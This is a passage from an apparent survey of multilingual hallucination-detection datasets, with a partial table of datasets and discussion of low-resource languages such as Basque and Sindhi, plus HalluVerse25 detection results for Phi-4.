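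| Mu-SHROOM | the same 14 | people | mostly a passage or other models' knowledge |
| MUCH | English, French, Spanish, German | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; people checked 200 answers | uncertainty |
| Uncertainty heads | English, Russian, Chinese, German | GPT-4o | uncertainty |
| X-Fact | 25, including Georgian and Tamil | professional fact-checkers | internal signals, on claims written by people |
| Islam and colleagues | 30, including Sindhi | GPT-4; people in five languages | a Wikipedia article |
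| Thoresen and Smart | English, German, Danish, Icelandic | errors inserted by GPT-5-mini | a passage |

Basque, Icelandic, Sindhi, Georgian and Tamil are the clearest candidates for low-resource languages here, although Tamil has far more text than Sindhi. Basque is the only one with results for standard uncertainty scores on a model's own answers, and GPT-4o labelled those answers. Focus had an average precision of 0.53, but the share of wrong text isn't known, so we can't tell how far above chance this is. Mu-SHROOM's roughly 100 human-labelled Basque answers would allow a better test, though a small one.

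Some other human-checked data sets show which kinds of error a model can recognise in someone else's text, not whether it is uncertain when it makes such errors itself. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), a language model inserted errors into sentences from biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish, and people verified the results. Phi-4, a small open model, recognised 93% of the changed names and other entities in Arabic and 91% in Turkish. It recognised far fewer of the errors that affected a whole sentence: 30% in Arabic, 22% in Turkish and 20% in English. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) adds Hindi and further tasks.

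Alvi and colleagues tested Amharic, but their detector gives each answer a single score. MultiWikiQHalluA's inserted errors could help train detectors in many languages that have no other data of this kind. Before relying on such a detector, it would be worth having a speaker of the language label claims from a few hundred real answers, including some that the detector didn't flag.
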